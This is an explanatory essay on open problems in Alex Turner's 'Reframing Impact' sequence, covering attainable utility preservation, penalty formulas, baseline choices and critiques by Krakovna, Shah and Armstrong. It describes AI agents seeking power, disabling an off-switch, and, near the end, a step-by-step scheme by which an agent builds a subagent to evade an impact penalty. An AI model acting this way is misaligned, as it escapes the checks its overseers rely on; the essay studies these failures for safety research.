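# Open problems in Alex Turner's conclusion to "Reframing Impact"

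## What the post claimed and what it left open

*Reframing Impact* is a sequence of essays about how to keep a capable AI agent from causing a catastrophe when its designers have given it a slightly wrong objective. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, published it in 2019 and 2020 under the pseudonym TurnTrout on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The index (TurnTrout, 2019) lists fifteen posts in three parts, which cover what impact is, how agents affect one another, and how to restrain an agent's impact.

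The short closing post recaps the argument in drawings, thanks people, explains some jokes hidden in the artwork, and assigns a probability to each of seven claims. It doesn't list open problems, so a reader has to gather them from those probabilities and the two footnotes under them, from the earlier posts (one has an appendix of remaining problems), and from the comments, where Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, two researchers who had worked on the same question, objected at length.

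Turner wanted an impact measure, which is a score for how much an action affects things. Designers can subtract this score from the agent's reward. In the opening post, also called *Reframing Impact*, Turner argued that such a measure might stop a powerful agent from ruining things without assuming anything about the agent's objective. By contrast, a safeguard built on value learning, in which a system learns what people want, goes wrong if the learning does. A safeguard is supposed to work even when the main plan fails.

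### Attainable utility

A robot has to cross a room to reach a door, and a vase is in the way. A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as stepping left or doing nothing. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each action in each state. Here it is 1 for the step that reaches the door and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later reward count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reward on the first step counts in full, on the second 0.9 as much, and on the third 0.81 as much.

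The straight route takes two steps, the first onto the vase, and the detour takes four. The straight route is therefore worth 0.9 and the detour $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so a robot that maximizes only this reward breaks the vase.

The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward, averaged over chance events, that any policy can collect starting from state $s$. At the robot's starting point it is 0.9. The action value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and every later action is optimal. If the robot does nothing for one step, its action value is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) also calls $V^*$ "attainable utility". It can measure how good the robot's position is for goals other than its own, such as keeping the vase whole or painting the walls.

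In Turner's theory, something has an impact on you if it changes how well you can get what you want. Turner had earlier held a rival view, that impact is mostly physical change, such as particles moving or a vase breaking. But failing a critical exam can wreck years of plans while moving hardly any matter, and jumbling a cluster of stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change that harmed no one's plans. Turner also asked readers to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus, once with their ordinary knowledge and once with no idea what anything is made of. The bonus feels equally big both times, which is evidence against any theory that ties the feeling to a particular account of what the world is made of.

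On this view, impact depends on whose goal is at stake. Turning a planet's pebbles into obsidian would matter only to a creature that hoards pebbles. But an asteroid strike is bad for almost everybody because it makes almost every goal harder to reach.

Readers tested the theory in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post in which Turner stated it. One described a taxi driver who hears the passenger's destination. The news completely changes the driver's next half hour, yet no address is better for the driver than another. Turner replied that this feels like learning a fact, which isn't the feeling the theory is about. Another commenter imagined the destruction of a distant planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out, which seemed like a big deal to the commenter but not to Turner. When a reader worried that the claim might be a tautology, Turner agreed that it was, and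 defended it as a correction to earlier work, almost none of which had acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. That seems a fair defence of a definition, but the evidence for the theory as psychology was thin. It consisted of Turner's introspection and some 20 people who had read the first part and recognized the feeling.

### The penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) turns the idea into a reward. Alongside the task reward $R$, the designers pick an auxiliary reward, which serves only as a measuring instrument. In its basic form, with one auxiliary reward, the agent receives

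$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \left| Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

where $\varnothing$ is doing nothing and $\lambda$, the penalty strength, sets how heavily the change counts. The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability costs as much as a loss of the same size. With several auxiliary rewards, the designers average the differences.

In the robot example, suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole. If the robot does nothing now, it can keep the vase whole forever, which gives an attainable utility of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If it steps on the vase, that attainable utility drops to 0. The difference is 10, so with $\lambda = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.5 and the straight route is worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. The detour leaves the vase alone, incurs no penalty and is still worth 0.729, so the robot takes it.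 If $\lambda$ is 0.01 instead, the penalty shrinks to 0.1, the straight route is worth 0.8, and the robot goes back to breaking the vase. Its choice depends heavily on $\lambda$ and on what exactly "doing nothing" means.

Whoever wrote the auxiliary reward in that example already knew that the vase mattered. AUP is interesting because the designers may not have to know. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli point out that breaking a vase interferes with every objective involving vases, and spilled paint interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor. Those objectives probably include the one the designers should have written down, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In their tests on tiny grid worlds, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers, and five of them were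 enough.

Random auxiliary rewards don't work in a large world, because the agent can't learn their action values. So for SafeLife, a game with billions of states built on Conway's Game of Life, Turner and colleagues derived a single auxiliary reward from a small network trained to compress the agent's observations. They gave the network no information about which patterns were fragile. On the task where new cells appear at random, the AUP agent caused 39 percent as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 111 percent as much reward. On another task, it avoided only a quarter of the ordinary agent's side effects.

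### From side effects to power

Vases are a simple first case, but the fear behind the sequence is that a clever enough agent will take over. The equation has an obvious gap there, because it protects the agent's abilities, while in a catastrophe people lose theirs. Closing the gap requires some link between the agent's abilities and people's.

Turner connects unaligned goals to catastrophe through power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. Money, materials and staying switched on help with nearly anything, so an agent whose goal differs from ours has a reason to acquire them more or less regardless of what that goal is. Past a certain point, it acquires them at our expense. Turner states this as the catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC): unaligned goals tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophe because of the incentive to seek power. If the agent gains nothing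 from having more power, it has no reason to take ours, so the proposal is to reward it for the task and penalize it for gaining power.

Turner calls this proposal AUP-conceptual, with "power" taken in the everyday sense and not defined by a formula. Turner's example is an agent that makes paperclips. It should find some narrow improvement in how it makes them, rather than build lots of factories, copy itself, or sit idle. The agent only has to keep track of what it is able to do, not the effects of its actions throughout the world, and nobody has to describe human values to it.

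The backwards reading doesn't hold strictly, because the conjecture only describes what *tends* to happen. Turner allowed exceptions, such as a goal that values harming people for its own sake. An agent with that goal could do terrible things without wanting any extra power.

Shah's more basic complaint was that he didn't know what the proposal meant. Turner had summarized it as optimizing an objective without becoming more able to optimize it, but pursuing a goal over time consists mostly of getting into a better position to reach it. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month and will fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel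 that yields fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them. The factory order sounds clear because a human manager already has a rough sense of what counts as an upgrade, which a formula would have to supply.

A commenter raised a similar doubt, asking whether an AI asked to invent a better solar cell would make a forbidden gain in power by first reading a materials science textbook. Turner said it depends on how much power the reading brings compared with other plans, so the penalty is a trade-off rather than a hard cap. The difficulty then becomes how to choose $\lambda$.

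Turner stated some limits outright. The penalty restricts well-meaning agents as well as dangerous ones, so people can't use an AUP agent to secure the future against other, worse AI systems. The conjecture covers individual smart agents and leaves out the slower harm that many of them might cause together. Developers can also switch the penalty off at any time.

### The seven credences

This section lists Turner's beliefs at the end of "Reframing Impact", from most to least confident. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a reward signal.

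| Claim | Credence |
| --- | --- |
| Attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| AUP-conceptual prevents catastrophe, assuming the CCC | 85% |
| Agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary reward signals generally try to take over the world | 75% |
| The CCC is true | 70% |
| Some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for subhuman agents on an extremely wide class of real-world tasks | 65% |
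| For superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility is better than penalizing gains in other attainable utilities | 65% |
| A simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists, in the outer alignment sense | 25% |

"Outer alignment" restricts the last claim to the objective as written, leaving aside whether training produces an agent that pursues it. (A copy of the list in a LessWrong comment has 35 percent there.)

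The 85 percent is conditional on the conjecture, so Turner's figures imply a probability of about 60 percent ($0.70 \times 0.85 = 0.595$) that the conjecture is true and AUP-conceptual prevents catastrophe. He gave only 25 percent to a simple formula, so his largest doubt was about getting from the concept to the mathematics. Even if the concept works in every case where a simple formula exists, there is still about a 35 percent probability that the concept works but no simple formula captures it.

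That doubt came from Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, who had pointed out that an agent can defeat the penalty by restricting its own future actions. For instance, it could build a subagent, a second agent that holds the first one back and does the work in its place. The measured attainable utility then stays flat while the subagent can act without restriction. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. The open problem behind the 25 percent is to find a formula that a very capable agent can't exploit. The missing 15 points on AUP-conceptual reflect Shah's question about what it means to gain power.

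Turner attached footnotes to the conjecture, held with 70 percent confidence, and to the takeover claim, held with 75 percent. The first footnote noted that a goal can lead to catastrophe directly or through power-seeking, and that Krakovna had intuitions pointing the other way. How much of the danger comes from power-seeking is therefore an open question. In the second, Turner conceded that the theorems on power-seeking cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments, conditions that real agents don't meet. It remained to be shown that the results also hold for trained agents. Turner has since added a warning to some of the posts, saying that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as the agent's goal.

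Turner narrowed the side-effects claim within about a year, in a June 2021 note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, the post on experimental results written with Neale Ratzlaff. Turner still expected AUP to solve a significant part of the problem for subhuman agents, but limited this expectation to one agent working for one principal, and expected trouble when the agent has no body. When a robot knocks something over nearby, its options change, so the penalty registers the damage. Harm on the other side of the world may leave the agent's options unchanged. The 65 percent figure had therefore obscured the problem of detecting distant side effects.

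The other 65 percent concerns the most disputed choice in the sequence, using the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. Turner had come to think that a superhuman agent would find ways around almost any other auxiliary reward, becoming far better at its own goal while its measured ability to earn the auxiliary reward stayed the same. Krakovna and Shah both thought the choice was a mistake.

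## Which abilities the penalty should measure

Every version of AUP needs an auxiliary reward, and that choice decides which of the agent's abilities count. Turner began with random ones.

### One random goal in SafeLife

SafeLife is a large grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbors they have. The agent walks around in it, creating and destroying cells. Some cells are green and form fragile patterns. They don't affect the task reward, so an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid them. Turner and colleagues scored the damage by comparing the green cells at the end of a level with where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

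The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to train an encoder, which learned to compress the screen into a single number. That number served as the auxiliary reward. A second network then learned, over a million steps, how much of that reward the agent could get after each action. After that, the agent trained on its task with the penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The weight rose slowly to give the agent time to learn, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty from the start stands still.

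The table compares AUP on four tasks with an agent that learned from the task reward alone using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build gray cells in marked areas | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| The same, with more green cells around | 63% | lower than PPO's |
| The same, while new yellow cells keep appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
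| Remove red cells | about 75% | equal to PPO's |

A cruder agent, penalized for every cell that differed from the start of the level, caused less damage than AUP when removing red cells and when building among many green ones. But it consistently earned less reward, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. In the three tasks without random cells, the agent causes nearly all the change, so penalizing change is a good way to penalize damage. DQN, an older learning algorithm with no penalty, learned slowly on the easy building task and did very badly with the random cells.

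Turner and colleagues suspected that one arbitrary number can protect green patterns because wrecking a pattern makes many goals harder to reach at once, probably including whichever goal the number measures. They also proved that reversible actions can't change attainable utility by much. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, if the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With their discount factor of 0.97 and $k = 5$, the limit is 4.7, whereas an irreversible change could reduce attainable utility by up to 33. So the agent incurs little penalty for pushing a crate aside and putting it back, but may incur a large one for wedging it into a corner.

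The correlation between goals was a guess, though, and one result fits it badly. More auxiliary rewards had meant fewer side effects in the tiny grid worlds, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one, and the researchers couldn't say why. The penalized agent also learned some tasks faster than the ordinary one, so they wondered whether the penalty accidentally provided information about the task. If so, preserved options don't explain all of the improvement. The kind of arbitrary number also mattered. When they replaced the encoder with a random formula applied to a shrunken screen, the benefit nearly vanished on some tasks, though the penalty still removed 48 percent of PPO's side effects on the task with the random cells.

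Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, were mostly impressed, but one doubted that the method would carry over to realistic settings. There may be no obvious way to do nothing there, and a long spell of random exploration may be impractical. (In a factory, 100,000 random actions would do the damage that the penalty is supposed to prevent.)

Krakovna raised a more general doubt on the podcast AXRP (2021). The host, Daniel Filan, asked why steering a hurricane into a major city is a side effect when other changes in the weather aren't, if not because people care about the city. Krakovna answered that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point Shah had made before. Random rewards worked in SafeLife because the agent's other goals also depended on what people wanted to keep, which may not be true in other environments.

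### How an agent could get around an auxiliary reward

For a superhuman agent, Turner considered a simple auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. The ability to survive is a good stand-in for power, since money, allies and control of the world all help an agent stay on. The penalty would therefore apply to gaining any of these.

But a clever enough agent could get around it. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that watches its behavior. If the agent starts working towards survival for its own sake, the machine limits it to the level of survival it had at the beginning. The agent's measured ability to survive therefore never rises, and it can gain as much power as it likes for making paperclips. The same trick works with a random auxiliary reward.

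Turner's answer was to use the task reward $R$ as the auxiliary reward. The penalty then measures the agent's ability to earn $R$, so the agent can't get better at $R$ without changing what the penalty measures. The agent is maximizing the penalized reward $R_{\text{AUP}}$ rather than $R$, but limiting its ability to earn $R$ also limits its ability to earn $R_{\text{AUP}}$. This is because the penalty only ever subtracts, so the agent can never expect more $R_{\text{AUP}}$ than $R$.

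### Equation 5

That substitution broke other parts of the formula, which Turner then repaired one at a time.

Action values include the reward for the action itself. In the earlier example, the robot's action value is 1 for stepping through the door and 0.9 for waiting, and the whole difference is the reward its designers want it to collect. So Turner excluded immediate reward and compared only what the agent could attain from the next state onward. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if collecting immediate reward is safe.

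Turner next changed how the penalty was scaled. He had been dividing it by the agent's attainable utility after inaction, which makes the penalty smaller as the agent gets stronger. He thought it should get larger instead. An agent might go from 50 to 90 percent of its best possible score by being more useful to its designers, but going from 90 to 99 percent probably means taking things away from people. He therefore divided by what the agent loses if it does nothing for one step, and when that loss is zero, the agent should do nothing.

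Finally, he stopped penalizing decreases. An agent that uses up a one-time opportunity, or follows a deliberately modest plan, becomes less able to earn $R$, and there is no reason to discourage that. The result is the fifth equation in Turner's post:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\ 0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

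Here $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$, $s_\varnothing$ is the state that follows inaction, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance.

Turner tried the formula on one small grid world, in which an off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it. Under the basic version of AUP, the agent disables the switch and finishes the level whenever $\lambda$ is at most 1. Under equation 5, it does so only when $\lambda$ is at most 0.125. These thresholds aren't directly comparable, because $\lambda$ multiplies different quantities in the two formulas. According to Turner, the penalty under equation 5 came from following the best policy on the way to the goal, so the test doesn't show that the formula treats disabling an off-switch differently from any other useful step.

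### Does it leave anything between everything and nothing?

If neither the best action nor inaction earns any immediate reward, the formula gives the best action the same penalty however large its gain. In that case, $V^*_R(s)$ is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]$ and $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$ is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)]$. The denominator is therefore $\gamma$ times the numerator, and the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot's first step across a room gets a penalty of $1.11\lambda$, and so does the first step of a plan to take over the planet, if that is the agent's best plan.

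Shah derived this in the comments and objected that the penalty should depend on whether the best policy actually gains power. He also concluded that the penalties along an endless best route add up to infinity, so the agent could never settle into it. This conclusion is too strong because he didn't discount the penalties. With discounting, the penalties after the first step add up to $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\lambda$ here, and a route with enough reward is still worth taking.

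Shah then tried removing the denominator. If the world is predictable and doesn't change when the agent does nothing, and reward depends only on the state, most of the terms cancel from one step to the next. What remains is equivalent to a penalty in every state proportional to $V^*_R(s)$, or how good the agent's position is. He thought this was more like satisficing (settling for a good enough result) than measuring power.

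Krakovna expected such a penalty to conflict directly with the task, leaving an agent that either maximizes its reward or does nothing, depending on $\lambda$. The robot and vase example supports this. The straight route, over the vase, has one penalized step and is worth $0.9 - 1.11\lambda$. The detour has two penalized steps and is worth $0.729 - 1.9\lambda$, which is lower for every $\lambda$, so the robot never takes it. The robot breaks the vase when $\lambda$ is below $0.81$ and stands still when it is above that.

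To settle the matter, Krakovna proposed an environment with three possible outcomes. The agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first outcome for some $\lambda$, instead of switching directly between the other two. Krakovna wanted to leave out subagents so that the environment would test only power-seeking. Turner thought implementing a related test by Stuart Armstrong would be a good project for a newcomer to the field. No results from the strawberry test seem to have appeared.

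A small example gives mixed results. Suppose the agent needs two steps to move the strawberry, picking it up and putting it down, and earns 1 on the second. Taking over the world takes three steps, after which the agent earns 10 on every step forever, whatever else it does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the takeover is worth $0.9^3 \times 100 = 72.9$. It remains available while the agent handles the strawberry, so picking up the strawberry doesn't raise the agent's attainable utility and incurs no penalty. The takeover incurs a total penalty of about $3\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 24, the agent puts the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, which is the outcome Krakovna asked for.

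Suppose instead that the takeover earns only 1 per step, which makes it worth 7.29. Then picking up the strawberry raises what the agent can attain, because the best plan from there is to put it down and then take over. Below $\lambda = 2.42$ the agent takes over immediately, and above it the agent does nothing, as Krakovna predicted. So equation 5 can permit modest work when a drastic plan with a far higher reward is available throughout. Without such a plan, it may penalize the modest work as a power grab.

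Another commenter found a related problem. Suppose an agent can either get a reward of 1 per step by repeating some action, or work for several steps towards a larger reward that doesn't require many resources. The formula may lead the agent to keep repeating the action. Turner agreed that the formula penalizes reasonable long-term planning more than the versions with a separate auxiliary reward do.

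### Whose ability matters

Even if the formula worked as intended, it would limit only the agent's abilities. Shah saw the agent's overall power as one way to connect these with people's abilities. If the agent's power stays low, people can presumably pursue their own goals about as well as before. He accepted that keeping its power low would probably work, but doubted that penalizing the agent's ability to earn its own reward would keep its power low, unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent did nothing.

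Turner replied that an agent gains power for its own purposes, so the penalty should measure its ability to achieve those purposes. He added to the factory-manager example three plans for a paperclip maker. It could make ten paperclips a day, make ten a day while controlling a worldwide conglomerate that could make millions but never does, or take over the planet and make millions. The first two plans have the same output, but only the first leaves the agent about as capable as it was. This suggests there is a real distinction to capture, even if equation 5 doesn't capture it.

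Shah also had a reason to expect any such formula to diverge from the concept. In Turner's theory, impact requires a change in expectations. An optimal agent in a predictable world already expects to carry out its best plan, including any takeover, so carrying it out changes none of its expectations. A formula therefore has to create a difference artificially. It might measure a proxy for power, which the agent can game, or compare the plan with what a less capable agent would do, which fails to use what the real agent knows.

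Krakovna's other complaint was about ordinary side effects. The task reward in the robot example has nothing to do with vases, so no setting of equation 5 will protect a vase. Krakovna therefore expected agent-reward AUP to do badly in SafeLife, and found it misleading for the sequence to present the SafeLife results and then recommend a different method. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether the primary reward would work as the auxiliary reward and called this a very interesting experiment, but the published paper doesn't include it.

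Turner agreed that the variant would do badly there but said it was meant for a different danger. He argued that as long as people had power over a superintelligent system, it might avoid breaking vases simply to stay out of trouble. He thought it most important that people keep that power, and said that designers who can't prevent power-seeking certainly can't prevent both power-seeking and broken vases. He added that people in SafeLife act on the level only through the agent, so preserving the agent's abilities preserves theirs, though he had no general rule for when this holds. Krakovna replied that an agent that seeks no power but destroys every green pattern will do little to reassure someone who cares about the patterns.

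By the end of the exchange, Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as hoped, though he still felt there might be a better way to express the idea. Elsewhere in the comments, he said that equation 5 wasn't safe for an artificial general intelligence and that nobody should put it in one. Krakovna thought that a formula with so many repairs probably needed more, and she suspected that a simpler one existed, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

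### What became of the idea

Two years later, Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), returned to the original form of AUP, which uses a range of auxiliary tasks. It has no chapter devoted to agent-reward AUP. Turner states in the introduction that the thesis doesn't offer a reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives a clearer account of what a side-effect penalty is for. It describes a game between a person and an AI. Both can see the state of the world, but only the person knows the true reward function, and the AI has to start acting before the person reveals it. The AI's best strategy is to maximize expected performance over the objectives the person might plausibly have. If it breaks a vase before then, it will do badly if the person turns out to want the vase.

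This gives a principled answer to which abilities the penalty should measure. It should measure the ability to pursue each plausible objective, weighted by how likely that objective is. Designers have to supply those weights, which brings human values back in, as Krakovna had said on AXRP. But the game doesn't replace agent-reward AUP, which Turner intended to penalize gains in power. The game's solution to the side-effect problem may encourage those gains, because an AI preparing for many possible objectives has good reason to gather resources.

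Shah noted in a newsletter summary of the sequence that Turner was more excited about AUP as a way to clarify concepts than as a solution. By 2022, Krakovna had stopped working on impact measures and agreed with Turner that they weren't very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion.

In October 2024, Turner wrote that the low-impact work hadn't yet mattered for advanced AI. AI had developed differently from what he had imagined between 2018 and 2021, when he expected progress to take longer and to come through robotics and reinforcement learning. He now thought a robot built on a language model would be unlikely to take a request to clean a room so literally that it broke the vases to save time, although it might break them by mispredicting the effects of its actions. He could still imagine giving a language model an extra output that estimates future reward, and using AUP to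 train the model to check with its user before doing anything drastic. He added that simply asking the model to check in might be enough. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tried AUP on such agents.

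## What an action is compared with, and how strong the penalty should be

An AUP penalty is the difference between the situation an action leads to and a baseline. In the vase example the baseline was simple, because nothing in the room moved unless the robot did. But in most places, things break, people eat their lunch, and the agent's earlier actions are still having effects. Designers have to decide which of these changes count against the agent.

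### Four baselines

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent was switched on.
- **Present state:** the world just before the action.
- **Inaction since the start:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent, having done everything it has done so far, did nothing for this one step.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used a conveyor belt to show why the choice of baseline matters. A vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the vase in the baseline breaks. After rescuing the vase and collecting the reward, the agent is therefore penalized on every later step because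 the vase is still whole. If that penalty is 0.1 per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase off the belt brings a total penalty of 1.5. To avoid this, the agent puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which is known as offsetting.

Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to prevent this. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the agent does nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving it alone.

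Comparing with the starting state also prevents offsetting, since the vase was whole at the start, but it penalizes changes no matter who causes them. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would be a change from the starting state, so the agent has a reason to snatch the dish away. Comparing with the present state has a similar flaw, because an agent with an unrelated task would have a reason to save the vase just to prevent a change.

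Stepwise inaction alone can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it lands, the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers can deal with this by simulating two futures, one where the agent acts and then waits and one where it only waits, and comparing them some steps later. These simulations are called inaction rollouts.

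### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested several variants in five small gridworlds. Across the five, the agent had to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner, avoid bumping into a pacing person, leave an off-switch working, rescue a vase without then returning it to danger, and let a pallet reach the person it was moving towards.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
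| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP, stepwise inaction with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction since the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalizing only losses of ability | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
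| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Krakovna's measure, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner and colleagues tested it using a baseline of inaction since the start. They expected it to pass every test if it used their own baseline and also penalized making states easier to reach. The agent with no penalty passes the last two tests because they check for bad behavior that a penalty can introduce.

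The variants differ most on the off-switch, which ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. Without rollouts, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it on the next. With rollouts, the action is compared with the shutdown that would follow if the agent did nothing, so the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the researchers' discount factor of 0.996. If the agent is penalized only for losses, the penalty doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch, since staying on isn't a loss.

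The only agent that passed every test used a perfect model of its world to look nine steps ahead, and nobody can supply such a model outside a gridworld.

### When doing nothing causes the crash

Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash. Stepwise inaction makes the crash the baseline, so steering safely round the bend counts as the impact.

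Rollouts don't fix this. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a car that accelerates towards its destination and then keeps rolling unless it brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. When the car accelerates, it receives a penalty for the predicted collision, and that penalty stays the same whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if it does nothing, so the collision adds no further penalty, while braking probably does.

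The other three baselines contain a living pedestrian, so they give the car a reason to brake. A commenter suggested using the present state for this reason. Turner liked that baseline and said he kept coming back to it, but it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because the agent is on now and letting someone switch it off would count as an enormous change. Turner also suggested training a less capable agent and using its behavior as the baseline, to represent what normally happens.

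Braking is a form of offsetting because it undoes the effect of having accelerated, and closing the front door behind you when you go to the shop is another. Stepwise inaction discourages this useful offsetting along with the harmful kind. Krakovna therefore went back to comparing with inaction since the start, and proposed using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent earns 1 for every step the vase is whole, rather than once for the rescue, a penalty of 0.1 won't make it put the vase back.

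This requires a well-written task reward, which an impact measure was supposed to make less necessary. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of a cure for cancer. People who would have died live and do things, and it seems hard to list all those good consequences in a reward function. The agent has a reason to cancel any that the designers leave out, because they are departures from the baseline. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline once the agent finishes its task, but called this hacky and had no good answer.

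In an earlier exchange with Shah, Krakovna said it was an open question whether any baseline could meet every requirement that seems sensible. Shah suspected that no natural baseline exists. He argued that if you judge another driver's impact by imagining they had stayed home, you should imagine every other driver at home too, and then you'd feel the impact of not being able to drive 120 miles an hour on an empty road. He was talking about how people perceive impact, and thought the baseline worked better for agents in training, where each episode has a clear start. Stepwise inaction is still used despite these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for much the same reasons Turner and colleagues gave.

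### The subagent

A very capable agent can exploit stepwise inaction more directly. Whenever the agent does nothing, its action and the baseline are identical and the penalty is zero. If it can build a subagent to do its work, it can then do nothing forever, so only a penalty during construction could stop it. Stuart Armstrong, developing an objection from a commenter called Ofer, showed how the agent could avoid that penalty too:

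1. The builder needs ten turns to make a subagent that will pursue the task reward.
2. It programs the subagent with two rules. If construction finishes on turn 10, the subagent holds the builder back during turn 11 and starts work on turn 12. If construction finishes on turn 11, it starts work on turn 12 without holding anyone back.
3. On each turn of construction, the penalty compares carrying on with pausing once. The work starts on turn 12 either way, so the builder's attainable utility is the same and the penalty is zero.
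4. The builder finishes on time and does nothing from then on. The penalty stays at zero, whatever the subagent does.

The builder never actually pauses, so it doesn't matter that a second pause would cost something. (Under equation 5, it also needs a slightly better plan that it never uses, because an agent following that formula does nothing whenever pausing is as good as its best action.)

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* uses a separate auxiliary reward for reaching a red button. An agent builds a robot without legs, programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely, and then attaches the legs. The agent's own route to the button stays the same length throughout, so the agent receives no penalty.

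Rollouts solve part of this problem. If they assume that the builder will follow some policy other than inaction, the subagent can protect the builder's abilities for as long as the builder follows that policy, and do anything it likes otherwise. If they assume inaction, this trick fails, because the builder really is doing nothing and the subagent can't tell the simulated future from the real one. But from then on, the comparison works like inaction since the start, which has its own loophole. The penalty depends on what the builder could do if it tried. If the builder walks past the red button, it is penalized for becoming more able to press it. An independent subagent can walk past without a penalty, provided it doesn't press the button. So the penalty, which was meant to stop the agent from gaining abilities, only stops the subagent from using them. Armstrong concluded that this mostly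 neutralizes AUP.

He saw subagents as just a vivid example of how an agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions. For instance, a robot could disable its ability to turn while walking and then go straight past the button. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to do its work.

Turner wasn't convinced that the problem was fatal. He doubted that an agent penalized for getting better at its own task would find building an all-powerful subagent the most efficient way to avoid small penalties. He also noted that people had declared AUP doomed several times before, over problems that turned out to come from fixable design choices. He conceded that this problem had remained after all his other fixes, which was some evidence that it was harder.

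Several people proposed fixes. One commenter considered deleting the inaction term from the penalty, but noticed that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal. Krakovna suggested auxiliary rewards for reaching particular states, so that creating a subagent would show up in the rollouts. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answered that designers would have to define "subagent", which he thought was probably impossible. He added that the penalty for creating a subagent would have to be larger than the penalties the original agent avoids by having it. Krakovna disagreed about the definition but accepted the second point.

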